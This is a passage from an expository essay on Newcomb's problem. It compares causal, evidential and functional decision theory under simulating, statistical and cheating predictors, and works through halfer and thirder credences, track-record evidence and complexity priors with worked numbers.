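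Cooper and colleagues turn this into a Newcomb problem. Their predictor starts by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random, with probability 0.5. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The forecast is therefore right half the time after heads and always right after tails, which makes the predictor 75% accurate overall.

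There is one agent after heads and there are two after tails, as in Beauty's case. A halfer keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it between the real and simulated agents, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. A thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three possibilities: real after heads, real after tails, and simulated. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is

halfing: (1/4) × 1,000,000 − (3/4) × 1,000 = 249,250 dollars

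thirding: (1/3) × 1,000,000 − (2/3) × 1,000 = 332,667 dollars

Both take one box.

### How sure of a simulation do you need to be?

The two methods can lead to different choices when simulation is unlikely. Let s be your credence that the predictor runs one perfect simulation of you, and suppose that otherwise its forecast has no causal connection with your choice.

A thirder counts one real agent in every case and a simulated one in a fraction s of cases. Their credence in being simulated is therefore s/(1 + s), and the expected gain from one-boxing under CDT is

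(sM − K) / (1 + s)

This is positive when s exceeds K/M, just as the general rule requires.

A halfer's credence in being simulated is s/2, so their expected gain is

(s/2) × M − (1 − s/2) × K

This is positive when s exceeds 2K/(M + K). The halfer needs almost twice as much confidence in the simulation.

| | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that you are simulated | s/(1 + s) | s/2 |
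| Take one box if s exceeds | K/M | 2K/(M + K) |
| With M = 1,000K | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| With M = 10K | 10% | 18% |

With the usual prizes, few people would give simulation a probability in the gap between 0.1% and 0.2%. With a prize ratio of ten the gap is much wider, and someone who gives simulation a 15% chance would have to decide which answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem they accept before choosing.

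Running more simulations can widen the gap further. Suppose the predictor, if it simulates you, runs n simulations and follows the choice of one picked at random. A thirder's odds of being simulated rise in proportion to n, but each simulation's chance of being picked falls in the same proportion. The gain from one-boxing is (sM − K)/(1 + sn). Since n affects the size of this gain but not its sign, the threshold for s stays at K/M.

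A halfer divides a fixed credence of s equally among the n simulations and the real agent. Each simulated agent gets s/(n + 1), and the threshold rises to (n + 1)K/(M + nK).

| Number of simulations | Thirding: one-box if s exceeds | Halfing: one-box if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 99 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.0% |

This is a bad result for the combination of CDT and halfing. A predictor that runs 99 simulations and uses one fills the box as often as a predictor that runs one. Cooper and colleagues point out in a more general model that whatever a predictor can do with N simulations, it can also do with N + 1 by ignoring one. Yet a halfer who gives the 99-simulation predictor a 5% chance takes both boxes. On average, a policy of taking one box would have earned them $49,000 more.

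Thirding also has a strange consequence. Someone who starts out giving a 0.1% chance to a predictor that runs a million simulations will, on facing the boxes, be 99.9% sure of being one of the simulations. A halfer can reasonably object that nobody should become so confident in a theory merely because it implies that there are many people like them. But this doesn't lead the thirder to a worse choice here, because each simulated agent's choice matters so rarely.

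### Why thirding agrees with the best policy

Return to the predictor that tosses a coin. Before the situation arises, you could choose a probability p of taking one box, which the real and simulated agents would both use. Raising p from 0 to 1 costs the real agent K in every case. It also gains M in the half of cases where a simulation exists. So one-boxing improves your prospects by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 499,000 dollars

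A thirder at the boxes adds up the same gains and losses. There are on average 1.5 agents in this situation, one real and half of one simulated. Dividing each of those numbers by 1.5 gives the thirder's credences of 2/3 in being real and 1/3 in being simulated, and dividing 499,000 dollars by 1.5 gives the thirder's gain of 332,667 dollars. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which act is better, so a thirder who follows CDT must favour the same act as somebody choosing a policy in advance. No single divisor gives the halfer's gain for every set of prizes, because the halfer gives the real agent three times the weight of the simulated one, although real agents are only twice as common.

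Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, proved a general version of this for decision-makers who may face the same choice more than once without knowing whether they have faced it before. If a policy is best in advance, someone with thirding beliefs never gains by departing from it on one occasion while following it on all the others. They prove this by writing the expected payoff as a function of the probability of each act and showing that the slope of this function, divided by the expected number of occasions, is the comparison such a person makes.

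Their standard example is an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second of two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and driving past both leads to a motel (1). The exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has passed one. His best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3.

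With this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 in being at the first. If he leaves now, he expects (2/5) × 4, or 1.6. If he drives on and keeps to the plan at any later exit, he expects (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With halfing, his credence in being at the first exit would be 2/3. Driving on would then be worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would want to abandon the best plan.

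The result depends on the driver treating only his present choice as open. If he instead assumes that whatever he decides now will apply at both exits, then with the same thirding beliefs he would want to leave with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning appealing and called the conflict a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Their reply seems right if the driver can control only what he does at the exit in front of him, as CDT assumes.

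Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a bet that halfers lose. Chance decides, with equal probability, whether a person will face one decision or two that they can't tell apart. At each decision, somebody offers the person a bet that pays 1.10 dollars if there is only one decision and costs 1 dollar if there are two. A halfer expects to gain 5 cents from each bet and always accepts. But when there are two decisions, the halfer accepts twice and loses 2 dollars, and so loses 45 cents on average. A thirder refuses the bet. Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless said they had no firm view about which beliefs were right.

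### Halfing suits evidential decision theory

A halfer who follows EDT would refuse the bet as well. They would treat accepting once as a sign that they accept both times, and so expect to lose 2 dollars when there are two decisions. The same thing happens with the coin-tossing predictor. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 999,000 dollars more if the coin landed tails, because the real and simulated agents will both do it, and 1,000 dollars less if the coin landed heads. With halfing, the expected gain is

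0.5 × 999,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,000 dollars

which is exactly the figure for a policy chosen in advance.

A follower of EDT who uses thirding would give tails a credence of 2/3 and calculate an expected gain of 665,667 dollars from one-boxing. This calculation counts the simulation twice, because it makes tails more probable for containing two agents and then credits each agent with what both do. The mistake can change the choice. If the chance of a simulation were 0.07%, a policy of one-boxing would lose 300 dollars on average, but a thirder who follows EDT would expect to gain about 400 dollars from it.

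For this reason, the EDT figures in the worked example use your unadjusted credences in the methods, and the CDT figures use credences adjusted for the number of agents. Game theorists use the same pairings. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines two standards of rational play, one combining CDT with thirding and the other combining EDT with a form of halfing. The standards are equivalent in any game where the player never faces the same situation twice without knowing it. They can differ in a Newcomb problem with a simulation, because the real and simulated agents face what seems to be the same choice in a single run.

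### Does the agreement show that thirding is correct?

Piccione and Rubinstein's result guarantees that a thirder who follows CDT will accept the best policy once it is in place, but not that they will reject a worse one. For example, they may keep to a worse policy when the predictor goes by the majority of three simulations.

Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT always gets the highest expected payoff in what he calls additive games, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes doesn't. In these games, the effect of each choice on the total payoff doesn't depend on the other choices, and no choice affects how many more there will be or what the player knows when making them. Newcomb's problem with one simulation is additive, since the simulated agent's choice decides whether the real agent gets M and the real agent's choice decides whether K is added. A halfer who follows CDT and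 thinks there is a 0.15% chance that the predictor uses a simulation will take both boxes, though a policy of taking one would be worth 500 dollars more.

He nonetheless warns against inferring the right beliefs from the payoffs. In one of his games, Beauty knows that she will wake exactly three times and must press Left or Right each time. She gets 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it every time. Suppose she is sure that her presses on the other two days are either both Left or both Right. Under CDT, pressing Right today is worth 100 dollars more than pressing Left in either case. She therefore presses Right on all three days and gets 100 dollars, although pressing Left every time would have paid 200. Her beliefs can't be blamed for this, since everyone agrees that she should give each day a credence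 of 1/3.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin with a 99% chance of leaving the game as it is and a 1% chance of replacing it with one that pays 100 dollars for every press of Left. If Beauty swapped these probabilities by mistake, she would press Left and make more money, but her belief would still be wrong. Conitzer concludes that the success of thirding in additive games doesn't necessarily settle what Beauty ought to believe.

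That caution seems justified, but an agent facing the boxes doesn't have to settle the question. If it follows CDT and wants its choice to agree with the best policy, it should use thirding weights, whatever it thinks about Sleeping Beauty. A convinced halfer can reject that aim, arguing that an agent should act on what it believes now rather than on what it would have planned.

The agreement also holds only when the forecast depends on your choice through copies of you. In the sceptical example above, a thirder who follows CDT takes both boxes. A one-boxing policy would still be associated with better results on average, because it would be evidence about a statistical forecast. Cooper and colleagues judge policies by that evidential standard, but note that a follower of CDT may judge them differently, depending on when the policy is chosen. For example, if the predictor read your DNA at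 birth, CDT would recommend a two-boxing policy at any later time.

### A predictor that knows more about you than you do

The discussion so far has taken the accuracy of each method as given. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, derives the dependence between your choice and the prediction from your beliefs about what the predictor knows. He separates the part of a person that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, so that you can be unsure what you are about to do. Let p be your probability, before choosing, that you will take one box. It must be strictly between 0 and 1, because you can't work out what to expect given an act to which you assign probability 0.

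Hoang's predictor starts from the same prior as you and applies Bayes' rule to everything you know plus some extra data. It calculates a probability, ω, that you will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. You don't know ω, but the average value you expect for it must be p, your own probability that you will take one box. If you expected the extra data to raise the probability on average, you should have raised your own already. Let σ² be the variance of ω, the average squared distance of ω from p, which measures how widely you expect ω to vary.

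If you knew ω, you would adopt it as your own probability of one-boxing, because the predictor has all your evidence and more. For each value of ω, then, you would take one box with probability ω and the box would be full with probability ω, independently of each other. The probability that both happen is the average of ω², which equals p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the probability that the box is full if you take one box, and a similar calculation covers two-boxing:

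full, if you take one box: p + σ²/p

full, if you take both: p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between these is d, which simplifies to σ²/(p(1 − p)). Hoang proves that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when d is at least K/M. This matches the general rule except when d exactly equals K/M. His expected payoffs are conditional on the act, so the result applies to EDT. A follower of plain CDT takes both boxes whatever σ² is.

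The denominator p(1 − p) measures how unsure you are about your own choice, and the numerator measures how much of that uncertainty you expect the predictor's extra data to remove. Here are some cases in which you think you are equally likely to take one box or both:

| What you think ω is | σ² | d | Lead of one-boxing, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51, with equal probability | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | −600 |
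| 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 or 0.99, with equal probability | 0.2401 | 0.9604 | 959,400 |

In the first row, the predictor has the same data as you, and Hoang shows that you should then take both boxes, however large M is. The last row is close to what he calls a quasi-omniscient predictor, one whose ω is never far from 0 or 1. For any fixed p and any M greater than K, one-boxing becomes better once the predictor is close enough to omniscient. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data can never reduce σ², so more data can only favour one-boxing.

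With the usual prizes, the threshold is very low. For someone who is evenly undecided, ω only needs to vary by about 1.6 percentage points either side of 0.5, which a predictor might achieve after reading a few of their emails.

Hoang's formula gives a precise version of the tickle defence, in which noticing your own inclinations removes the evidence that your act would provide. As you learn more about the causes of your choice, the predictor knows less about them that you don't, and d falls towards zero. The formula also shows how two EDT followers facing the same predictor can reasonably disagree, if only one of them thinks they fully understand their own mind.

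Hoang's assumptions are demanding, and he considers what happens without them. If you have all the predictor's data, you can calculate ω yourself, and you should take both boxes if you think the predictor's random draw is unrelated to your choice. If you and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, as real people and predictors would, you can no longer simply adopt ω as your own probability, and the proof fails. Hoang expects that one-boxing would still be favoured if the predictor had more data than you, and two-boxing if you had more, but he doesn't prove this.

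Hoang also drops the assumption that you and the predictor share a prior. You would then need a prior over the predictor's possible priors as well as over its data. He conjectures that one-boxing would still be the better choice if you thought the predictor was close enough to omniscient and gave positive probability to the prior it actually used.

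## What evidence can reveal the method, and what if your own choice is evidence?

To use the rule for combining methods, you need a credence in each one. Your most likely evidence is a record of past forecasts, since most versions of Newcomb's problem include one.

### Learning from a track record

Suppose you start out 5% confident that the predictor simulates people and is right 99.9% of the time, and 95% confident that it uses statistics and is right 80% of the time. You then watch it make twenty forecasts, all correct. The probability of such a run is 0.999 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 0.980, if the predictor simulates people. If it uses statistics, the probability is 0.8 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 0.0115. The run is about 85 times as probable under simulation, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 85:

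prior odds of simulation: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

posterior odds: 0.0526 × 85 = 4.47

Odds of 4.47 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of about 82%.

A single mistake would undo this, because the simulator errs once in a thousand forecasts and the statistical predictor once in five. An error therefore divides the odds of simulation by 200. If the twenty-first forecast were wrong, your credence in simulation would fall to about 2%, and it would take another 24 successes to restore it.

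With the usual prizes, the record wouldn't change anyone's choice. A follower of FDT, or of CDT with thirding, would take one box from the start, because 5% is far above the threshold of about 0.1%. If M were only ten times K, the threshold would be about 10%, and they would switch from two boxes to one after the fourth correct forecast.

This calculation assumes that you know how accurate a statistical predictor would be, which you usually don't. Suppose you think every accuracy between 50% and 100% is equally probable. The probability that a statistical predictor gets twenty successes is then 0.095, because the most accurate ones would often do so. The odds of simulation rise by a factor of only ten, and your credence in it reaches 35% instead of 82%. It would be 71% after a hundred successes and 91% after a thousand. With further successes it would slowly fall, because a simulator that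 errs once in a thousand forecasts should have made a mistake by then.

The record is also less impressive if nearly all the earlier players made the same choice.

### Methods that no record can separate

You can't learn from a predictor's track record whether it uses simulation or analyses source code if both methods are right 99.9% of the time. After a million forecasts, the ratio of your credences in the two methods is the same as at the start.

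For a follower of CDT, this means that the prior can settle the choice permanently. Suppose two people both use thirding and watch the same million forecasts, but one began with a credence of 0.05% in simulation and the other with 0.5%. The first takes both boxes and the second takes one. Further forecasts won't bring them to agree, because shared evidence reduces differences between priors only if it has different probabilities under the rival hypotheses.

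Followers of EDT and FDT don't have this problem in this case, because they treat the two methods alike. But followers of FDT do have it if the alternative to simulation is a statistical method that is also right 99.9% of the time.

### Does near-perfect accuracy imply a simulation?

The problem would be less serious if simulation were the only way to be that accurate. Aaronson calls the task of predicting your choice "you-complete", adapting a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, a machine that could reliably predict whether you will take one box could predict anything else you might do.

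Neal reaches a similar conclusion by considering what data a predictor could use. A statistical predictor can improve by recording more about each person. But if it records everything down to the strengths of individual synapses, nobody in its data will closely resemble you, so it can't look up how people like you have chosen. It would have to understand how brains work and apply that knowledge to yours. Your choice might also depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether your pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% seems to require a detailed simulation of your thoughts and surroundings. He had already argued in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that simulation was the only plausible way to predict accurately.

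Neal's claim is too strong if, in Bayesian terms, it means that a long perfect record has almost no chance of arising under any other method. Wolfgang's objection to Aaronson also applies to Neal, whose examples of memories and pencils matter only for people who waver. Suppose a predictor is always right about people who have made up their minds and right half the time about waverers. It will reach 99.99% accuracy if no more than one player in 5,000 wavers. So few waverers would be surprising in a random sample of people, but the predictor may turn away anyone it finds hard to read, and then it might achieve a near-perfect record with a questionnaire. It would therefore help to know how many people it has refused to play with.

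A near-perfect record could count against simulation. If simulators were right only 95% of the time, because some people chose differently from their simulations, they would almost never be right a thousand times in a row. Such a record would point towards trickery or something stranger. According to *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, some philosophers think a perfect predictor implies a time machine.

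A modest record doesn't rule out simulation either. In one of Neal's examples, every player uses a randomising device. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that knows which half each player belongs to will be right only 80% of the time.

### More informative tests

Players who choose at random can reveal more about the predictor's method than many ordinary players, because the possible methods differ in which kinds of randomness they can predict.

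You could add up the digits of your phone number and take one box if the total is even. Neal points out that this seems random to you, since you don't know the total until you work it out. But a simulation with your memories would get the same total. To forecast a coin toss, the predictor would also have to simulate your thumb, the coin and the air in the room.

A device that bases its output on quantum measurements is even harder to predict. Aaronson explains that experiments on pairs of entangled particles, combined with a theorem by the physicist John Bell, rule out any hidden pattern that fixes the results in advance, unless there is faster-than-light communication or an elaborate prearranged correlation among particles, instruments and brains. So a predictor that uses only facts about the past should do no better than chance.

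| Method | Choice by phone number | Choice by coin toss | Choice by quantum device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about similar people | Right half the time | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Simulation of the agent only | Nearly always right | Right half the time | Right half the time |
| Simulation of the agent and the room | Nearly always right | Nearly always right, if it is precise enough | Right half the time |
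| Trickery after the choice, or information from the future | Always right | Always right | Always right |

Ten correct forecasts about people who used their phone numbers to choose would multiply the odds of simulation over statistics by about a thousand. Twenty correct forecasts about people who used a quantum device to choose would have a probability of less than one in a million under any method in the first three rows. These tests don't work under Nozick's rule against coin-tossing. They also can't distinguish simulation from a sound analysis of source code, which would also get a program's arithmetic right.

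You can also ask what the predictor examined. Neal's simulator needs very detailed measurements of your brain, body and surroundings. Suppose that after the twenty successes you learn that the predictor only gave people a questionnaire. If you think a statistical predictor is fifty times as likely as a simulator to do this, your credence that the predictor is a simulator drops from 82% to 8%.

Timing is also evidence about the method. If you deliberate for ten hours and the predictor filled the boxes one minute after examining you, a simulation would have had to run 600 times as fast as your thoughts. Neal notes that a slower computer would be enough if the predictor could slow time for you with a strong gravitational field, though he calls this utterly impractical.

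A very short gap between forecast and choice suggests a method that needs neither a simulation nor data about similar people. According to Neal, the philosopher Peter Slezak proposed a predictor that uses brain recordings to detect a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal dismisses the proposal because the player has no time to deliberate after the forecast. If a real predictor worked this way, your deliberation would influence its reading, so even a follower of CDT would have reason to decide to take one box before the reading.

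### Signs of cheating

Neal reports that the philosopher Phyllis McKay (2004) asked whether someone facing a perfect predictor might reasonably conclude that their choice affects what the predictor did earlier. She decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered the possibility of cheating instead. It is sensible to suspect cheating, and more so when the predictor has a good record.

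A follower of plain CDT who is sure of being the real agent might give a 0.05% chance to a trickster who changes the contents of the box after the choice, and otherwise expect a statistical predictor that is right 80% of the time. At first they should take both boxes, because 0.05% is below the 0.1% threshold for taking one. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds of trickery by 1.25, so four are enough to pass the threshold. After twenty, the probability of trickery is 4.2%, and taking one box is worth about 40,600 dollars more than taking both. So the predictor's record can change someone's choice even if their theory gives no direct weight to accuracy.

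The record would look the same if the earlier players were stooges, and in that case you should take both boxes under every theory. With the usual prizes, you don't need to know which kind of cheating is more likely, because taking one box costs only $1,000 if the players were stooges and gains $999,000 if the trickster is waiting to see what you do.

You could test for stooges by bringing your own players. To test for switching, you could have a friend look into the opaque box before anyone chooses and keep watching it. It would be suspicious if the predictor forbade this, or if it stopped succeeding when somebody was watching. The rules of the game may also reveal the trick. An online essay, *Newcomb's Paradox*, describes a mechanism that lets a player have the contents of either box but never both. Anyone who opens both must open the one with 1,000 dollars first. The mechanism produces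 the same results as a perfect predictor without predicting anything.

### When your choice is evidence about the method

So far, learning about the method has come before choosing. In some problems, your choice tells you something about the method as well.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, describes a predictor that sometimes fills the opaque box before you choose, on the basis of a forecast, and sometimes waits to see what you do. If it waits, it puts in the million only if you took one box. It moves first about half the time. A second predictor, which has an excellent record of forecasting both you and the first predictor, then tells you that one of two things is true:

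- you will take both boxes, and the first predictor will move after you
- you will take one box, and the first predictor has already moved

Let t be your credence that the first predictor will move after you. If it moves later, one-boxing gains M − K. If it has already moved, one-boxing loses K, assuming that you are sure you aren't a simulation. Under CDT, the expected gain from one-boxing is therefore

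t × M − K

A follower of CDT might then reason as follows:

1. The first predictor moves later about half the time, so t is 0.5. One-boxing is better by 499,000 dollars, and I should take one box.
2. If I'm going to take one box, the first predictor has almost certainly moved already. Then t is close to zero, and I should take both.
3. If I'm going to take both, it will almost certainly move after me. Then t is close to one, and I should take one box, which leads back to step 2.

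Each provisional decision is evidence about when the predictor acts, and that timing makes the other decision better. Bostrom leaves the follower of CDT switching back and forth between the two.

However, the circle requires a more accurate second predictor than he specifies. Suppose its statements are true 99% of the time. Once you lean towards one box, t is 0.01 and one-boxing is still better by 9,000 dollars, so Step 2 fails and you can settle on one box. With the usual prizes, the circle continues only if the second predictor's statements are true more than 99.9% of the time. If M were only ten times K, the threshold would be 90%.

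Even with a perfect second predictor, the two acts are equally good under CDT when t is 0.001, which happens when you are 99.9% sure that you will take one box. Neal cites several philosophers who think that a follower of CDT should look for such a balance and choose at random with those probabilities. On that view, Bostrom's chooser almost always takes one box.

There is no circle under EDT, because someone who takes one box will probably find it full whether the first predictor moved early or late. If the first predictor's forecasts are right 99% of the time and the second predictor's statements 99.99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,001 and two-boxing $1,001. Someone who follows FDT also takes one box, provided the first predictor analyses their decision procedure when it moves early.

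The same pattern could arise with a single predictor. Suppose it uses statistics for people whose group mostly takes one box and simulates everyone else. Leaning towards one box is evidence that it used statistics, which favours two-boxing under CDT. Leaning towards both is evidence that it simulated you, which favours one-boxing. The rule for combining methods doesn't cover this case. A follower of EDT needs to work out the credences they would have after each act, and a follower of CDT needs to check that their choice still looks best once they expect to make it.

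Some philosophers have looked for versions of CDT whose advice doesn't change as you make up your mind. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible theory of this kind can satisfy Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle says that if you would prefer an option however some unknown fact turned out, you should prefer it now. Giving up the principle would be awkward for Neal, because his case for taking both boxes when the predictor uses statistics depends on a step of this form. He reasons that you should take both if you knew the causal links, whatever they were, so you should also take both when you don't know them.

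### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed designed a problem in which your choice affects how you should bet on the forecast. The problem comes from a 2014 book. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains that the book defends EDT and criticises the arguments for CDT. One of those arguments is that a one-boxer could always have got 1,000 dollars more. Ahmed wanted to show that a follower of CDT can be open to the same complaint.

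In *Newcomb insurance*, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and otherwise nothing. After taking one box or both, but before looking inside, you have to bet on the forecast. Betting that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75. Betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. Both bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time. You know from the start that you will have to bet. The total payoffs in dollars are:

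| Your plan | The predictor forecast one-boxing | The predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that it was right | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet that it was right | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet that it was wrong | 175 | −25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time. Once you have chosen your boxes, betting that it was right has an expected value of 5 dollars, and betting that it was wrong has an expected value of −5 dollars. A follower of CDT therefore bets that it was right, but they too could have done better with another plan. Whatever the forecast was, taking one box and betting "right" pays 50 dollars less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays 50 dollars less than taking one and betting "wrong".

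Ahmed admits that the complaint also applies to EDT, under which the best plan is to take one box and bet that the forecast was right. At 80% accuracy this plan is worth 85 dollars. He argues that the complaint therefore can't be a reason to prefer CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, likewise finds the one-boxers' own argument from average winnings unconvincing. He describes a multi-stage problem in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and says one can construct such cases for almost any pair of theories.

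### Why Neal thinks statistics can't produce this problem

Neal replies to Ahmed that a statistical predictor could not create the problem for the people it is meant to test. A follower of CDT who chooses between whole plans rejects the two that always do worse than another, and both remaining plans include a bet that the forecast was wrong. Whether they lean towards taking one box or both, they come to expect that the predictor forecast that choice, which makes the other choice better.

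To show what happens next, Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A timer runs for ten hours, and whatever the display shows when it stops is the final choice. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the player can't tell exactly when time will run out. Whichever number is showing starts to look like the worse choice, so the player keeps pressing the button, and the display shows each number about half the time. The final choice is in effect random, even if the rules forbid tossing a coin.

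Whether the timer stops on "1" or "2" could depend on an uncomfortable chair or a passing thought about dinner, so statistics about similar people wouldn't reveal it. The player is at a point of balance only if they think each forecast is equally likely. Someone who chooses independently of such a forecast will match it half the time, so the predictor can't be 80% accurate about this player. Neal concludes that even that accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the player's thoughts.

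His argument also removes the conflict between planning and betting. A player who knows the forecast has only a 50% chance of being right should bet that it was wrong, which is worth 25 dollars on average. This bet is part of both of their remaining plans.

But this covers only some followers of CDT. Others will foresee that they'll bet on the forecast being right, and will choose their boxes with that in mind. They should take one box if they think a forecast of one-boxing is more likely than not, and both boxes otherwise. Leaning towards either choice then strengthens the belief that supports that choice, so they don't vacillate. A statistical predictor might well forecast their first impressions, and Ahmed's complaint fully applies to them. Neal replies that careful people shouldn't let a first impression decide the matter. That may be good advice, but the problem is still possible for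 people who ignore it.

### If the predictor simulates you

A simulation could create Newcomb insurance for everyone, but then you have to allow for being the simulated agent. Neal makes the same assumptions about the two agents as in the standard problem, and adds that you expect the other agent to adopt the plan you settle on. He averages the real agent's payoffs over the two possibilities:

| Your plan | The other agent takes one box, bets "right" | The other agent takes one box, bets "wrong" | The other agent takes both, bets "wrong" |
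|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | 125 | 100 | 50 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | 100 | 75 | 125 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | 50 | 125 | −25 |

The table omits taking both boxes and betting "right", which always does worse than taking one and betting "wrong". If you expect the other agent to take one box and bet "wrong", you do best by taking both and betting "wrong". But if you expect the other agent to do that too, you do best by switching back. So a follower of CDT can still keep switching between these two plans. If you instead expect the other agent to take one box and bet "right", you do best by doing the same. This is the only plan that still looks best once you expect both agents to follow it. Neal recommends it, and it is also the best plan under EDT.

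The case is harder if the transparent box holds some money. With 40 dollars in it, there is a second stable solution, worth 99.50 dollars on average, in which each agent takes one box with probability 0.65 and both with probability 0.35, and always bets "wrong". Neal follows the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in choosing the stable solution with the highest expected value, which is again to take one box and bet "right", for about 125 dollars. That seems sensible, but it adds a rule to CDT, because an agent who already expects the other to follow the second solution has no causal reason to change plans alone.

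Neal also doubts that such a simulation is realistic. If someone keeps changing their mind, a tiny error in simulating them could reverse their final choice. The simulation would have to be so exact that he wonders whether the real and simulated agents would still be two separate conscious beings.

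## Which prior over possible predictors is reasonable?

No track record can distinguish between prediction methods that make the same forecasts, so whether a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box can depend on their prior over those methods.

### Equal shares

The simplest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility you have no reason to favour. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities:

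| How you list the methods | Simulation gets |
|---|---|
| Simulation; anything else | 1/2 |
| Simulation; statistics; analysis of source code; luck | 1/4 |

Both lists describe the same predictor. You could also split simulation into simulating only the agent and simulating the agent with the room, which would raise simulation's share in the second list to 2/5. Elga's principle of equal credence doesn't help, because different methods belong to different possible worlds.

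If M were only three times K, a follower of CDT who uses thirding would take one box only if their credence in a perfect simulation were above 1/3. The first list would then favour taking one box, and the second would favour taking both. With the usual prizes, the threshold is about 0.1%, so indifference would put simulation below it only if the list had more than a thousand methods. Indifference therefore favours one-boxing in the standard problem, but only because it ignores everything you know about how hard each method is.

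### Feasibility

Bermúdez challenged philosophers to describe in full a case where a rational chooser could have the probabilities that Newcomb's problem requires. Neal replied with detailed designs for statistical predictors that need only today's technology. He says that simulating a person's thoughts may be beyond any possible technology. Nobody has a comparably detailed design for simulating a human being.

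In his 2013 essay on free will, Aaronson speculates that brains may amplify tiny quantum states that date back to the early universe and that nobody could measure without disturbing. If so, some choices would be unpredictable even to someone with unlimited engineering skill. He presents this as an open possibility, so it should lower your credence that the predictor works by simulation, but not to zero.

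You can turn such judgements into a prior by multiplying them. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that anyone could ever simulate a person well enough. If it is possible, you give this predictor a 1% chance of having the technology, and if the predictor has it, a 50% chance of using it on you. The product is 0.1%, which is right at the threshold. Doubling any of these guesses would make a thirder who follows CDT take one box, and halving any of them would make the thirder take both. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a factor of two, so feasibility alone may leave a human chooser undecided.

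The choice of prior is much clearer if the agent is a computer program. Anyone who has the program and a suitable computer can run it, whereas a statistical predictor would need data on many similar programs.

### Short programs

The complexity prior favours simple hypotheses. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) describe a standard version, the Solomonoff prior. It gives a program T the weight 2^−K(T), where K(T) is the length in bits of the shortest input that encodes T for a fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to less than one, so you rescale them before using them as probabilities.

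Suppose the agent is a program of 1,000 bits. Every hypothesis about its situation has to include those bits, because the agent is part of the world. The hypotheses differ in the instructions they add for the predictor. These lengths are invented for illustration:

| What the predictor does | Extra bits | Weight relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's code and copies its answer | 30 | 1 |
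| Looks up how similar agents chose | 40 | 1/1,024 |
| Runs a second copy of the code, stored separately | 1,030 | 2^−1,000 |

The instruction in the first row is short because it can point to code that the world already contains. Simulation gets 99.9% of the probability shared by the first two rows, although running the agent may take far more computation than looking up an answer in a table. For a human agent, the program would also have to specify how the predictor reads a brain and turns the result into something it can run. That could easily add more than ten bits, which would make statistics the simpler hypothesis.

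A penalty on running time can reverse the preference even for a program. Computer scientist Leonid Levin's rule adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. Suppose the agent deliberates for 2^50 steps, about a quadrillion, and the lookup takes 2^20, about a million. Simulation scores 30 + 50 = 80 and statistics scores 40 + 20 = 60. Because its score is 20 lower, statistics is favoured by 2^20, or about a million to one, and a thirder who follows CDT takes both boxes.

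However, this calculation counts only the predictor's steps. If the penalty applies to the whole world, both hypotheses include the 2^50 steps that the real agent takes. Simulating the agent doubles the total, which adds one bit to the penalty. The scores become 81 for simulation and about 90 for statistics, so simulation is favoured again, by about 512 to one. Someone who uses a speed penalty therefore has to say whose time it covers, and there is no obvious reason to penalise the predictor's time but not the agent's.

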